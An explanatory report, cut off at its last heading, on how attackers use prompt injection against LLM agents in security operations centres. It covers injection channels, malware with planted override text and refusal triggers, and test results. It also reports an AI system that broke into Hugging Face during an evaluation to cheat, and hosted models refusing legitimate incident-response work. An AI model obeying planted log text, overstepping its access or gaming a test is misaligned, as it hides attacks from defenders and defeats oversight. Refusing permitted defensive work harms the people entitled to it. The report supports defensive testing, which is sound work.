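# Security vulnerabilities of LLM agents deployed for automated cyber defence

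## How language-model agents are used in cyber defence

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems an organisation uses to record activity on its computer networks, search those records for signs of intrusion and respond when it finds one. Much of the work is reading log entries, suspicious emails, command histories and reports on known malicious files. Security companies and researchers now give some of that reading to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and increasingly let the models run searches and take actions as well. An LLM agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next step. Intruders can write some of the text these agents read, so they can try to steer an agent as well as evade it, including agents that can change the network they protect.

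### From log entry to repair

John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides the work of every security operations centre (SOC) into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. Suppose a company's public web server starts a command shell at three in the morning, which web servers rarely need to do. A sensor on the server records the time, the account, the program that started the shell and the full command line. This record is part of the company's telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that computer systems record about their own activity). It goes to a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system), where a rule matches the pattern and raises an alert.

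Alerts of this kind prompt most SOC work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said that alerts from endpoint security (sensors on laptops and servers) trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

The next step is triage, which first sorts alerts into harmless ones and ones to investigate. Someone has to look because an administrator's maintenance script can trigger the same rule as an intruder. If the alert needs investigation, an analyst checks what the shell did next, which addresses it contacted and whether other machines show the same traces. Remediation then contains or repairs the incident, for example by isolating the server, disabling an account or changing a configuration.

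An LLM agent can take over work at each of these points. Before any alert exists, it can draft detection rules. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one agent triages and investigates alerts. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive. It then assesses the alert's details and stops if it classifies the risk as low. Otherwise, it looks up file fingerprints, addresses and domains in Google's threat intelligence, checks when the organisation first saw them, searches network records and reconstructs the tree of processes. For the web server, that tree would show that the web software started the shell, along with everything the shell launched. The agent uses these findings to plan further searches. It then gives a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps. The investigation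 takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google says its agent reviews an alert in 60 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a person. Google also reported in June 2026 that the agent had investigated more than five million alerts. These are Google's own figures, and they measure speed and volume rather than how often the agent's verdicts were right.

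### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as adding a repeating cycle in which it observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result.

Ordinary software around the model executes the model's tool calls, which are structured requests such as a search for every process that the shell started. An operator writes the instructions once, covering the agent's role, the tools it may call and what a verdict must contain. When an alert arrives, the software places the instructions and the alert in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces output. The model then produces a tool call. The software runs it under the agent's credentials and appends the result to the context. The model processes the extended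 context and produces either another tool call or its verdict.

Results accumulate in the agent's context, so text that enters at the second step can still affect the action at the ninth. People also check less often than the agent acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by human oversight "at a frequency substantially lower than the action frequency".

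### Three levels of authority

An agent can advise and leave every action to a person, prepare an action and carry it out after a person approves, or act alone. The level of autonomy depends on the action, so the same agent may close an alert by itself but need approval to isolate a server.

By default, the prebuilt agents in CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* produce only information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can configure particular actions to wait for approval or to run autonomously, depending on the type of action or the sensitivity of the environment. CrowdStrike also claims over 98% accuracy for the product's triage of detections, measured as agreement with the decisions of its own expert analysts. This figure does not measure how well the agent resists alerts whose contents were written to mislead it.

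Google's documentation describes its triage agent as an adviser. The agent starts automatically but only produces a verdict and a list of suggestions. Google has also described support for closing alerts and for remediation, with analysts keeping control of high-impact actions.

Microsoft Perception is a set of security agents that the company presented at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, Perception's playbooks, which are coordinated steps for a security task, can start automatically when an incident meets conditions set by the customer, but security teams must approve high-impact actions. Four of Perception's defensive agents are generally available, including one for alert triage and one for investigating attacks.

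The clearest documented case of an agent acting alone is Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, it starts when a supported alert appears, classifies the alert and resolves it if it judges it to be a false alarm. Alerts it judges malicious stay open for an analyst. In May 2026, the agent was generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware, and in preview for some identity and cloud alerts. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but it removes the alert from the list of open alerts, so a wrong verdict can leave a real intrusion unexamined unless an analyst reviews the alerts the agent closed.

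Independent surveys show how common AI is in SOCs but measure only loosely how much authority it has. In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools; 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and 43% used them outside one. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) measures authority more directly. Of its 536 respondents, 78% worked in organisations that used AI in their security strategy. Among those users, 7% (between 5% and 6% of all respondents) described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight, 33% called theirs early production, and 21% were still experimenting.

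The 7% is only a rough measure for LLM agents, because the question covered AI in general, including older machine learning, and respondents judged their own autonomy. All of them came from organisations already implementing AI or planning to, which probably raises the share. Bromiley also works for a security company. Still, the low figure is consistent with another answer in the survey, where only 37% of respondents expressed confidence in AI decisions without human involvement for alert triage, 37% for incident response, and 30% for confirming that a threat is real.

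As of late 2026, commercial products exist at all three levels, and products that close some alerts autonomously are generally available. Vendors also sell tools to automate stronger actions, but neither survey measures how many customers have let an LLM agent isolate machines or disable accounts unsupervised. Practitioners disagree about how far customers should allow this.

### Prompt injection

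Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model depart from its operator's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that the model reads while working, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The indirect form matters more in a SOC, where the people typing are usually the organisation's own analysts. The intruder on the web server cannot type to the agent but chooses the wording of the command line, which the sensor records. When a search returns that record, the wording enters the model's context with the rest of the evidence.

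The weakness arises because a model receives the operator's instructions, the alert and every tool result as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each new token from that whole sequence. Markers show where each party's text begins and ends, and developers train models to give the operator's text more weight, but unusual wording can defeat this learned tendency. In database software, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and its data through separate channels, and the database never executes what arrives as data. Syed and colleagues state that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treat it as the main mechanism behind indirect prompt injection.

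An agent investigating an incident has to decide what to do next based on the data it reads. If a log entry shows a connection to a second server, for example, the agent should examine that server. A defender therefore cannot tell the model to let nothing in the data influence it. The model has to use meaning alone to distinguish facts relevant to the case from sentences that try to direct it, and an attacker can write sentences that look like both.

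Researchers measure the problem by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own definition of success. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 tool-using agents on 1,054 cases. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in about one case in four, and more often when the attackers reinforced the planted instruction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the weakness exists but does not give a rate for the models that SOCs use in 2026.

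### Why a defender is a special case

Any agent that reads web pages or email can encounter planted instructions. Most agents don't need to read hostile text, so their operators can reduce the exposure by restricting them to trusted sources. A security agent must read text written by attackers because that text is evidence. Microsoft's agent, for example, needs permission to read the content of emails to triage phishing reports, and Google's agent includes a tool for interpreting command lines, which an attacker may have written.

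Defensive agents also tend to hold high privileges. Microsoft's triage agent needs permission to manage alerts, and the company advises customers to grant only the permissions that the task requires. An agent that carries out remediation needs much broader permissions, such as those to cut machines off the network or suspend accounts. An attacker who manipulates such an agent can use its permissions without stealing them, and the resulting actions look like ordinary defence. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have given these agents the means to act but have not yet set firm limits on their authority or made their actions auditable. This conclusion applies to the research literature, whereas commercial products do come with permission roles and activity logs. However, a permission role only limits what a manipulated agent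 can reach and does not prevent the manipulation.

The last feature is that an attacker can trigger the agent. A security agent starts when an alert appears, and outsiders can cause alerts by running a noisy scan or sending an email suspicious enough for an employee to report. By contrast, someone who plants instructions on a web page for an office assistant must wait until a user sends the assistant there. Microsoft's agent runs automatically on each relevant new alert, and Google's investigates supported alerts automatically by default. The attacker therefore has some control over when the agent runs, what it reads and how many attempts to make. Google's agent also keeps no queue and does not automatically analyse alerts beyond its limit, so a flood of decoys could in principle keep the alert for the real attack from being investigated automatically.

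### Trained policies

Researchers were working on autonomous cyber defence, meaning software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a network without a person selecting each one, before LLM agents existed. Most of this work has used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, by trial and reward in a simulator. A common test is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated enterprise network in which five agents defend against a scripted attacker. At each step, a defender picks from a short list of actions: analyse a machine, place a decoy, remove a malicious process, restore a machine or block traffic between zones. The simulator deducts points when users lose service, whether the attacker or the defender's own repair caused the loss.

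Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, name three obstacles to using policies trained by reinforcement learning on real networks. The policies' choices are hard to explain, they transfer poorly to other networks and attackers, and training them requires a realistic simulator and many trials. The case for LLMs is that they can state a reason for every action, their training data already covers many kinds of network and threat, and defenders can use them as supplied, without building a simulator to train them in.

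Castro and colleagues translated the simulator's numerical observations into text and asked a language model for an action and a reason at every step. The model needed no training for the task, but it still needed preparation. Until the researchers defined the "Remove" action in the prompt, the model, relying on general knowledge, took it to mean disconnecting a machine, when in the simulator it deletes malicious processes. The model's reasons were readable, but some relied on misread messages from other defenders, and a stated reason may not reflect what determined the choice. The trained policies also scored better in the simulator and chose their actions far faster than the language model.

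An attacker cannot use text in a log to give instructions to a trained policy of this sort, because the policy takes in numbers in a fixed format. The attacker can still deceive it by behaving in ways that produce harmless-looking numbers. An LLM agent can interpret log formats and emails that it was not prepared for, but this ability to work from arbitrary text also exposes it to prompt injection.

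## Finding the inputs an attacker can write to

Any text an LLM agent reads can carry an attacker's instructions, so anyone deploying or evaluating an agent needs to know what it reads and who writes it. A threat model records this as part of describing who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. For a SOC agent, the easiest method is to work backwards from the LLM, listing every tool whose results enter its context and the fields in those results, then checking whether an outsider can choose the words in each field.

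The threat model in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) is a sensible minimum because it assumes a weak attacker. The attacker can send traffic to the organisation's public services but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log entry after collection. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs at some point, but not the wording of its instructions. Such an attacker can still get text to the model because servers log the traffic they receive. A single web request can contain both an attack and a sentence addressed to the model that will later examine that attack.

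A stronger attacker already controls one machine, like the intruder on the web server, and can choose the names of its files and scheduled tasks. Nakajima assumes such an attacker in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*. In the paper's laboratory demonstrations, an agent investigated machines through Velociraptor, a tool that collects forensic evidence across a network, and one Windows machine held planted text. Other attackers never access the network themselves, but publish a software package or a web page and wait for the organisation's agent to examine it.

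### Four outcomes to test for

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, lists four things an attacker can do by writing to an agent's inputs: hide a detection, plant a false lead, prevent analysis and trigger a harmful action.

Pandey and Bhujang count a detection as hidden when the agent calls a real attack harmless, leaves it out of a summary or plays it down. They found that a monitor looking only for an explicit "benign" label would miss nearly all the successful attacks on summaries.

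Nakajima planted text in one scheduled task that made the agent report another task, a genuine Microsoft Edge updater, as malicious and invent reasons for the accusation. Analysts who believe such a false lead may spend hours on the wrong task or close the investigation too early.

Denial of analysis stops the agent from reaching any conclusion, so a test that discards refusals and malformed answers as technical failures will miss it.

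In a harmful action, the agent uses its own tools on the attacker's behalf. Nakajima's agent ran commands with Velociraptor's elevated privileges, reached Linux machines connected to the same system and sent data out through a feature for enriching evidence. An agent whose tools cannot change anything or send data out cannot do this, but it can still hide a detection, raise a false lead or fail to answer.

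### Channels open to outsiders

Planted text can influence an agent only if a system records it, the store keeps it, and the agent's search returns it. A server may not log the field, a parser may cut off long values, and a search may return only a count of events. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, so their study does not show which fields survive in real storage, and they note that truncation and reformatting could help or hinder an attack. Seymour catalogues the fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tests whether text in each one reaches and steers an agent. An organisation can check its own systems by sending a harmless, unique marker through each channel, then looking for it in the SIEM and in the agent's recorded context.

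Text that one program has cleaned may survive in its original form elsewhere. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, describes a test in which Mandiant staff typed web-page code into a customer's chatbot. The chatbot cleaned the text for its reply, but the application log kept the original. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, the code loaded in a browser running in the background and gave them access to other cloud resources. The harm in this test came from a browser executing code, but instructions planted for a model could survive in a log in the same way.

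Some text reaches the agent without entering the SIEM. In one of Nakajima's demonstrations, the agent looked up a suspicious connection and received a web server's response. Text planted in the response headers, the lines of technical information sent with a page, made the agent suppress its finding. Whoever runs the server writes those headers. External threat reports are a similar input, since outsiders write them and the agent fetches them during an investigation.

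Attackers can also plant instructions in source code, which security teams increasingly ask models to review. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads instructions across the files of an open-source library. Asking an AI agent to assess the library is enough to let the attacker run code on the user's system.

The table sets out these channels. Its third column describes common arrangements, which vary between products and need checking in each deployment.

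| Channel | Who can write to it | Does the text survive and reach the model? | Outcome demonstrated or attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request fields | Anyone who can reach a public web server | Servers commonly log the requested address and the browser's name for itself, but often not the body of the request. | Hidden detection, on synthetic logs |
| DNS queries (requests to look up a domain name) | Anyone who can make a machine look up a name, for example through a link in an email | Usually yes where the organisation logs DNS, but a name holds at most 253 characters and normally no spaces. | Hidden detection, on synthetic logs |
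| Attempted usernames | Anyone who can reach a login page | Many systems log them. Some mask unknown names because people type passwords there by mistake. | Hidden detection, on synthetic logs |
| File and task names | Senders of attachments, publishers of packages, or an intruder on one machine | Endpoint sensors usually record them. The arguments of a scheduled task reached the agent in Nakajima's demonstrations. | Hidden detection, false lead and harmful action, in a laboratory |
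| Error messages | Anyone whose input an application copies into its log | Often yes, sometimes in a rawer form than users see. | Access to cloud resources, in a test by Mandiant |
| Tickets and user reports | Customers, employees, senders of emails that employees report, and account holders on public code sites | Ticket systems usually keep free text whole. It reaches any agent that reads tickets. | Test for all four |
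| Source code and documentation | Package publishers, and contributors whose changes a project accepts | Yes, though an agent may read only part of a long file. | Denial of analysis, attempted in real malware; harmful action, in research |
| External threat reports and lookups | Authors of the reports, and operators of the servers that the agent queries | They bypass the SIEM and enter the context when the agent fetches them. | Hidden detection through a server's response, in a laboratory |

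Pandey and Bhujang placed each planted text in one randomly chosen field, so their results show that web requests, DNS queries and usernames are risky as a group but don't rank them. When several agents work together, an attacker's text can also reach an agent through messages from the others.

### From a failed login to the agent's context

Suppose an outsider types a sentence into the username field of a company's remote-access page and keeps submitting it with wrong passwords until a rule against password guessing raises an alert. The table shows how the username gets from the page to the model.

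| Stage | What happens to the username | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | The outsider submits a sentence as the username. | How many characters does the field accept, and which ones? |
| Log entry | The server writes down the time, the source address, the failure and the attempted username. | Does the server record names that match no account, or mask them? |
| Collection | A parser splits the entry into labelled fields. | Does the parser shorten the value or alter quotation marks and line breaks? |
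| SIEM and alert | The SIEM stores the fields, and a rule raises an alert after a set number of failures. | Does the alert quote the username or only count the failures? |
| Agent's search | The agent requests the failed logins behind the alert, and the SIEM returns the records. | Which fields does the search return? |
| Context | The agent's software turns the records into text and appends them to the operator's instructions and the alert. | Does the username arrive whole, and does anything label it as untrusted? |

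The username is only a value in a labelled field until the last stage, when the agent's software adds it to the model's context. In the simplest arrangement that Pandey and Bhujang tested, the software wrote each field as a name and a value and joined the fields into one message. A more careful arrangement put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. In both arrangements, the model still processed the attacker's sentence.

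The repeated failures also trigger the agent, whose obvious next step is to read the records that contain the sentence. A SOC can block this path at any stage, for example by masking unknown usernames or by giving the agent a count of failures instead of the names. Either change removes evidence from the investigation, because the names an attacker tries can show whether they have a list of real employees.

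### Cases outside the laboratory

Since at least 2025, malware authors have planted text addressed to AI analysers. Public reports document this text well but contain much less evidence that it worked.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the earliest of these cases. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. It contained text telling any model that read it to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed on the two models Check Point tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis. The program looked half-finished, and Check Point could only guess at its author's motives.

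According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the company flagged a script during routine analysis in March 2026 on its platform for running customers' code. The script contained thousands of lines of comments in several languages assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare then planted similar comments in known malicious scripts and found that they misled some models and made others more suspicious.

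The security company Socket reported a different method in June 2026. It had found 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, according to SC Media. The malware, called Hades, steals software developers' passwords and access keys. Its main JavaScript file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) explains that the comment has no effect when the program runs, because JavaScript skips comments. But a scanner that feeds the beginning of the file to a model gives the model the comment before any malicious code.

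StepSecurity (2026), which analysed Hades independently, also found an instruction to classify the package as verified and clean. The attackers therefore seem to have intended one comment to produce either of two outcomes. A model that followed the instruction would report the package as clean, and a model that reacted to the weapons text would refuse to continue.

There is little evidence that the comment works. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, says that Anthropic's Claude stopped analysing an infected file during a test. This single informal test shows that such text can trigger a refusal, but not that Hades got past a scanner in use. Socket, quoted by Schneier on Security, described the comment as a practical trick against weak systems that send files to a model first. Conventional scanning, which looks for known patterns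 in a file, still detects the malware.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt from the same month, a program for spying on Apple computers that the researchers link with high confidence to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fabricated system messages about expired credentials, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. The messages imitate the markers that triage software places around a sample, so a model may mistake them for reports from its own system and abandon the work. SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the text and did not report testing it. Conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged the file by late June, but this is not evidence that the messages work, because those scanners do not follow instructions in a file.

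Mandiant's account comes from incident response rather than from examining a sample. In March 2026, the company responded to attacks by a group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which covers a later edition of Mandiant's report. The group compromised software that other organisations depended on, stole credentials for AI services, and used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. This is evidence that attackers use prompt injection in real intrusions, but it does not establish that any scanner gave a wrong verdict.

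Mandiant's and Socket's cases may also involve the same group, or one group copying another. SC Media notes that Hades follows the same pattern as Mini Shai-Hulud, earlier malware by TeamPCP.

None of these accounts documents a deployed SOC agent that reached a wrong conclusion because of planted text. That is only weak reassurance, because researchers found these samples through something other than the targeted model. If planted text had made an agent dismiss a real attack, anyone reviewing the case would have had little reason to look again.

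### How denial of analysis works

Hosted models, which a provider runs and customers reach over the internet, have two kinds of safeguard that can stop an agent. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons. Providers may also run filters that block a request before the model answers. Both act on the text in the request, and neither can reliably distinguish what the customer wrote from what a tool returned from a log.

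An attacker can therefore plant text on a forbidden topic and rely on the model to refuse, as its developers intended. A planted instruction to report that a file is clean works only if the model obeys it, and a well-trained model may ignore it, as o3 and GPT-4.1 did with Skynet. Training a model to resist planted instructions does not by itself prevent attacks that trigger a refusal, because the refusal comes from a different part of its training or from a filter outside the model.

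A single refusal can keep an agent stopped, because the forbidden text that triggered it stays in the context and the model is likely to refuse again when the agent retries. Andy Smith, chief executive of the security company Tracebit, said of attacking agents, "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing" (quoted in The Indian Express).

Attackers can prevent analysis without causing a refusal. macOS.Gaslight contains false system messages meant to make the agent give up because its tools appear broken. In Cloudflare's tests, scripts with 1,000 or more planted comments made some of the most capable models return garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict in the required format. An attacker can also exhaust the agent's budget with long or numerous inputs.

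The damage from a refusal depends on what the surrounding software does when the model returns no verdict. If the software sends the case to an analyst, the attacker has wasted some of the SOC's time. If it treats a missing verdict as a pass, the attacker has hidden the detection without deceiving the model. Cloudflare warns of this risk in automated systems that block code only when the model returns a definite answer. A test should therefore follow each refusal through to the final state of the alert, file or package.

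### The Hugging Face investigation

Real evidence can trigger refusals even if nobody has planted text to cause them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered this while investigating an intrusion in July 2026. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible, and that they had done it during an evaluation while searching for material that would help them cheat.

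According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own LLM-based triage helped detect the intrusion. To reconstruct what had happened, its staff first tried to process a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they refused "a large part of that work".

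Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its weights are open, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The team used it to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

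This is Hugging Face's own account, and it does not include the number of refused requests, so it cannot show how often a hosted model would fail in another investigation. It does show that a model can work well in daily triage while other models refuse to process detailed evidence from a serious incident. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

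### Refusals as a defence

Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, has used the same mechanism against attacking agents. Its decoys, called canaries, are fake resources that raise an alert when someone reads them. For *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit put a short text on a sensitive topic inside a fake secret and measured whether attacking agents stopped after reading it.

The trials took place in an Amazon Web Services account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses. Tracebit gave each agent a low-privileged account and told it to explore fully and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs had no decoys, and others had one fake secret that held the text. Tracebit scored 152 runs across both conditions and five models. With the fake secret present, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell on average from 57%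 to 5%, and the share that completed any of the ten attacks fell from 91% to 15%.

The text that worked depended on the model. Text on sensitive biological topics stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus's rate of gaining administrator access fell from 93% to zero. Text in Chinese on politically sensitive topics worked best on Chinese models reached through Chinese providers. Tracebit discarded most texts that caused a refusal in a short prompt, because they failed once an agent had tens of thousands of tokens of other material in its context. The comment in Hades may work better because it is at the start of the file, where a scanner's context is still short.

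The trials were small, with only about 15 runs per model in each condition if Tracebit divided them evenly. The baseline account had no decoy, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a fake secret. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes earlier Tracebit research in which the strongest agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average in an account with ordinary canaries. This suggests that a plain decoy does not stop an agent, and the drop in the new trials is too large for the decoy alone to be a likely explanation. Tracebit also has an interest in the result because it now offers the technique in its product.

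The company did not test OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, or models modified to remove their refusals. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) points out that the method works only against agents that have guardrails. A determined attacker can choose a model without them.

Defenders usually have less freedom because many SOCs buy an agent built on a hosted model and cannot switch off its safeguards. Their agents also routinely read attack commands and exploit code, which Hugging Face found can trigger refusals even without planted text. Tracebit's trials show that one short passage deep in an investigation can end a run, although the company tested attacking agents rather than defensive ones.

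An open-weight model may also be vulnerable to this. GLM 5.2, the model Hugging Face relied on, was one of the five Tracebit tested, and how often it gained administrator access fell from 64% to 6%. Tracebit reached the model through an outside provider, whose filters may account for some of the refusals, so the figure may not hold for a copy an organisation runs itself. An organisation that keeps such a model in reserve should test its own copy on real evidence from past incidents and on planted text about topics the model's developer restricts.

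## Testing agents that read logs and report

Some LLM agents only classify alerts, summarise logs or investigate incidents. An attacker who manipulates one of these agents makes its report wrong, for example by getting it to label a real attack harmless or investigate the wrong machine. Testers can check for this by planting text in a field that an outsider controls, running the agent on its normal task many times, and comparing the results with runs on the same records without the planted text.

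### Setting up the test

The clean runs matter because agents miss some attacks even when nobody has tampered with the records. If an agent calls 3 of 100 attack records harmless in a clean run, and 20 of the same 100 when they contain planted text, the planted text accounts for about 17 of the 20 errors. The test also needs ordinary harmless records, because an agent that labels everything malicious would otherwise get a perfect score.

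*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses measures of this kind from AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents that call tools. Besides the attack success rate, the researchers measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without planted text. For a triage agent, utility would be the share of alerts it judges correctly. Planted text can lower utility even when the agent never follows the instructions in it, for example by triggering a refusal.

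The tester should also record whether the planted text reached the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs of a log summariser on five small open models. A search step picked the records most relevant to the analyst's question, and the model saw only those. The planted text was in the field that records the browser's name and was meant to make the summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address.

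The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs, but average success rates across the nine test conditions ranged from 0% to 60.4%. The rate was 0% with one planted record among 100, but the search never returned that record, so this result doesn't show that the models resisted the attack. The rate was also 0% with one planted record among 50, even though the planted text reached the model every time.

The 60.4% success rate came from batches of ten records, where few other records accompanied the planted text. Analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious records, so a test should include small batches. When the researchers planted the text in several of the ten records, the success rate fell to 13.6%.

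### The Watchtower study

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang tested 48 combinations of four attack strategies, four defences and three tasks. Each combination used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. They planted text in one field of every malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, processed the entries one at a time.

The strategies differ in how they present the planted text. A direct override openly tells the model to drop its instructions and call the entry harmless. A persona attack is written as if by someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator who has already approved the activity. Context manipulation imitates the format around the data, for example with a fake end-of-log marker and a forged verdict. An obfuscated payload disguises an override as encoded text.

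The undefended version used plain fields. The second used tags with a warning that their contents were untrusted, and the third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The last kept the tags but not the filter, and restricted the answer to a fixed set of labels or pre-written sentences.

Direct overrides never made the model label a malicious entry harmless, and they succeeded on at most 15% of summaries and 9% of remediation recommendations. Obfuscated payloads never succeeded. The table gives the success rates for the two strategies that worked, with the study's overall averages in the last row.

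| Task and strategy | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, persona attack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labels, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summaries, persona attack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summaries, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation advice, persona attack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation advice, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
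| Average over all four strategies and three tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

A tester who tried only the direct override, the best-known attack, would have concluded that the classifier was safe. The averages also make the defences look more effective than they are, because half the figures in each average come from strategies that rarely or never worked. For persona attacks and context manipulation alone, the average attack success rate falls from about 50% without a defence to about 24% with fixed output. An attacker would probably use one of these two strategies. An organisation should look at the row for the task its own agent does.

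Fixed output had the lowest average attack success rate, but persona attacks on labels succeeded against it 33% of the time, compared with 15% for tags alone. The difference is larger than the study's margin of error, which is seven to nine percentage points for most of the main results. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that fixed output limits the answer too late, after the model has processed the false claim of authority, and that a narrow choice of labels tips more decisions towards "benign". They did not test this explanation separately.

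Every malicious entry in the study contained planted text, so there are no attack entries without it for comparison. The obfuscated payloads offer a partial substitute. They had a success rate of 0% on all three tasks, so the model did not miss these attacks when the planted text had no effect.

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program to stand in for the model, with success rates based on earlier research. The program predicted that, with no defence in place, direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries, but they suppressed none with the real model. Testers should therefore use the model they plan to deploy and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

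These percentages come from synthetic logs and a single small model, so they do not describe a commercial agent in 2026. The model also had no tools and saw no earlier results, whereas an investigating agent reads many records and may carry a mistake from one to the next.

### Why summaries fare worse than labels

Averaged over the four strategies, attacks on undefended summaries succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 21% for labels. With tags, the gap was wider, at 31% and 8%. Planted text can influence more decisions in a summary, because the model must select facts, decide which ones matter and word any uncertainty. A label requires only one choice from a short list, and an obvious sign of attack directly affects that choice.

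Context manipulation exploited this freedom. Without defences, 96% of the summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, though none carried an explicit "benign" label. In one example, the log contained clear signs of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request, but the summary described the entry as routine application traffic.

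Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An attack on a label succeeded only if the model chose "benign", while an attack on a summary could succeed in several ways. Which of the two is easier to attack also depends on the type of attack. With no defence in place, persona attacks succeeded more often against labels (68%) than against summaries (49%). Testers can make summaries easier to score by listing the facts each one must contain, such as the type of attack, the source and whether someone needs to act.

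### Summaries with altered facts

A log summary can report an attack and still mislead the analyst. Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrated this on three kinds of log. He published his first account on the company's *SpiderLabs Blog* in September 2025 and the full details of a Windows test there in January 2026. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how he planted instructions in the browser name of a web request and in the username of a failed remote login. In both cases, the model's summary replaced the real source address with a false one and did not mention the change.

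The Windows test used the event that Windows records after a failed logon. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, online documentation gave a 20-character limit for the username. Neaves submitted 120 characters each for the username and domain, and Windows recorded all 240. He then used the two fields to tell a model to name a payroll workstation as the source of the failed logon. The model's summary named that workstation, gave a false address and advised analysts to review that address.

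Neaves reported the long fields to Microsoft, whose security response centre decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision is defensible for Windows, because a log that cut names short would lose evidence, but it leaves whoever connects a model to the log to deal with the problem.

The Microsoft product in this test was Windows, and Neaves did not name the model that wrote the summary, so the result is not evidence about Microsoft's own security agents. He also published single demonstrations rather than success rates. The demonstrations are still useful for designing a test, because a scorer who checked only that the summary mentioned a failed logon would have passed it. Testers need to compare the addresses, machine names and accounts in each summary with the original record.

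### How the analyst's request changed the result

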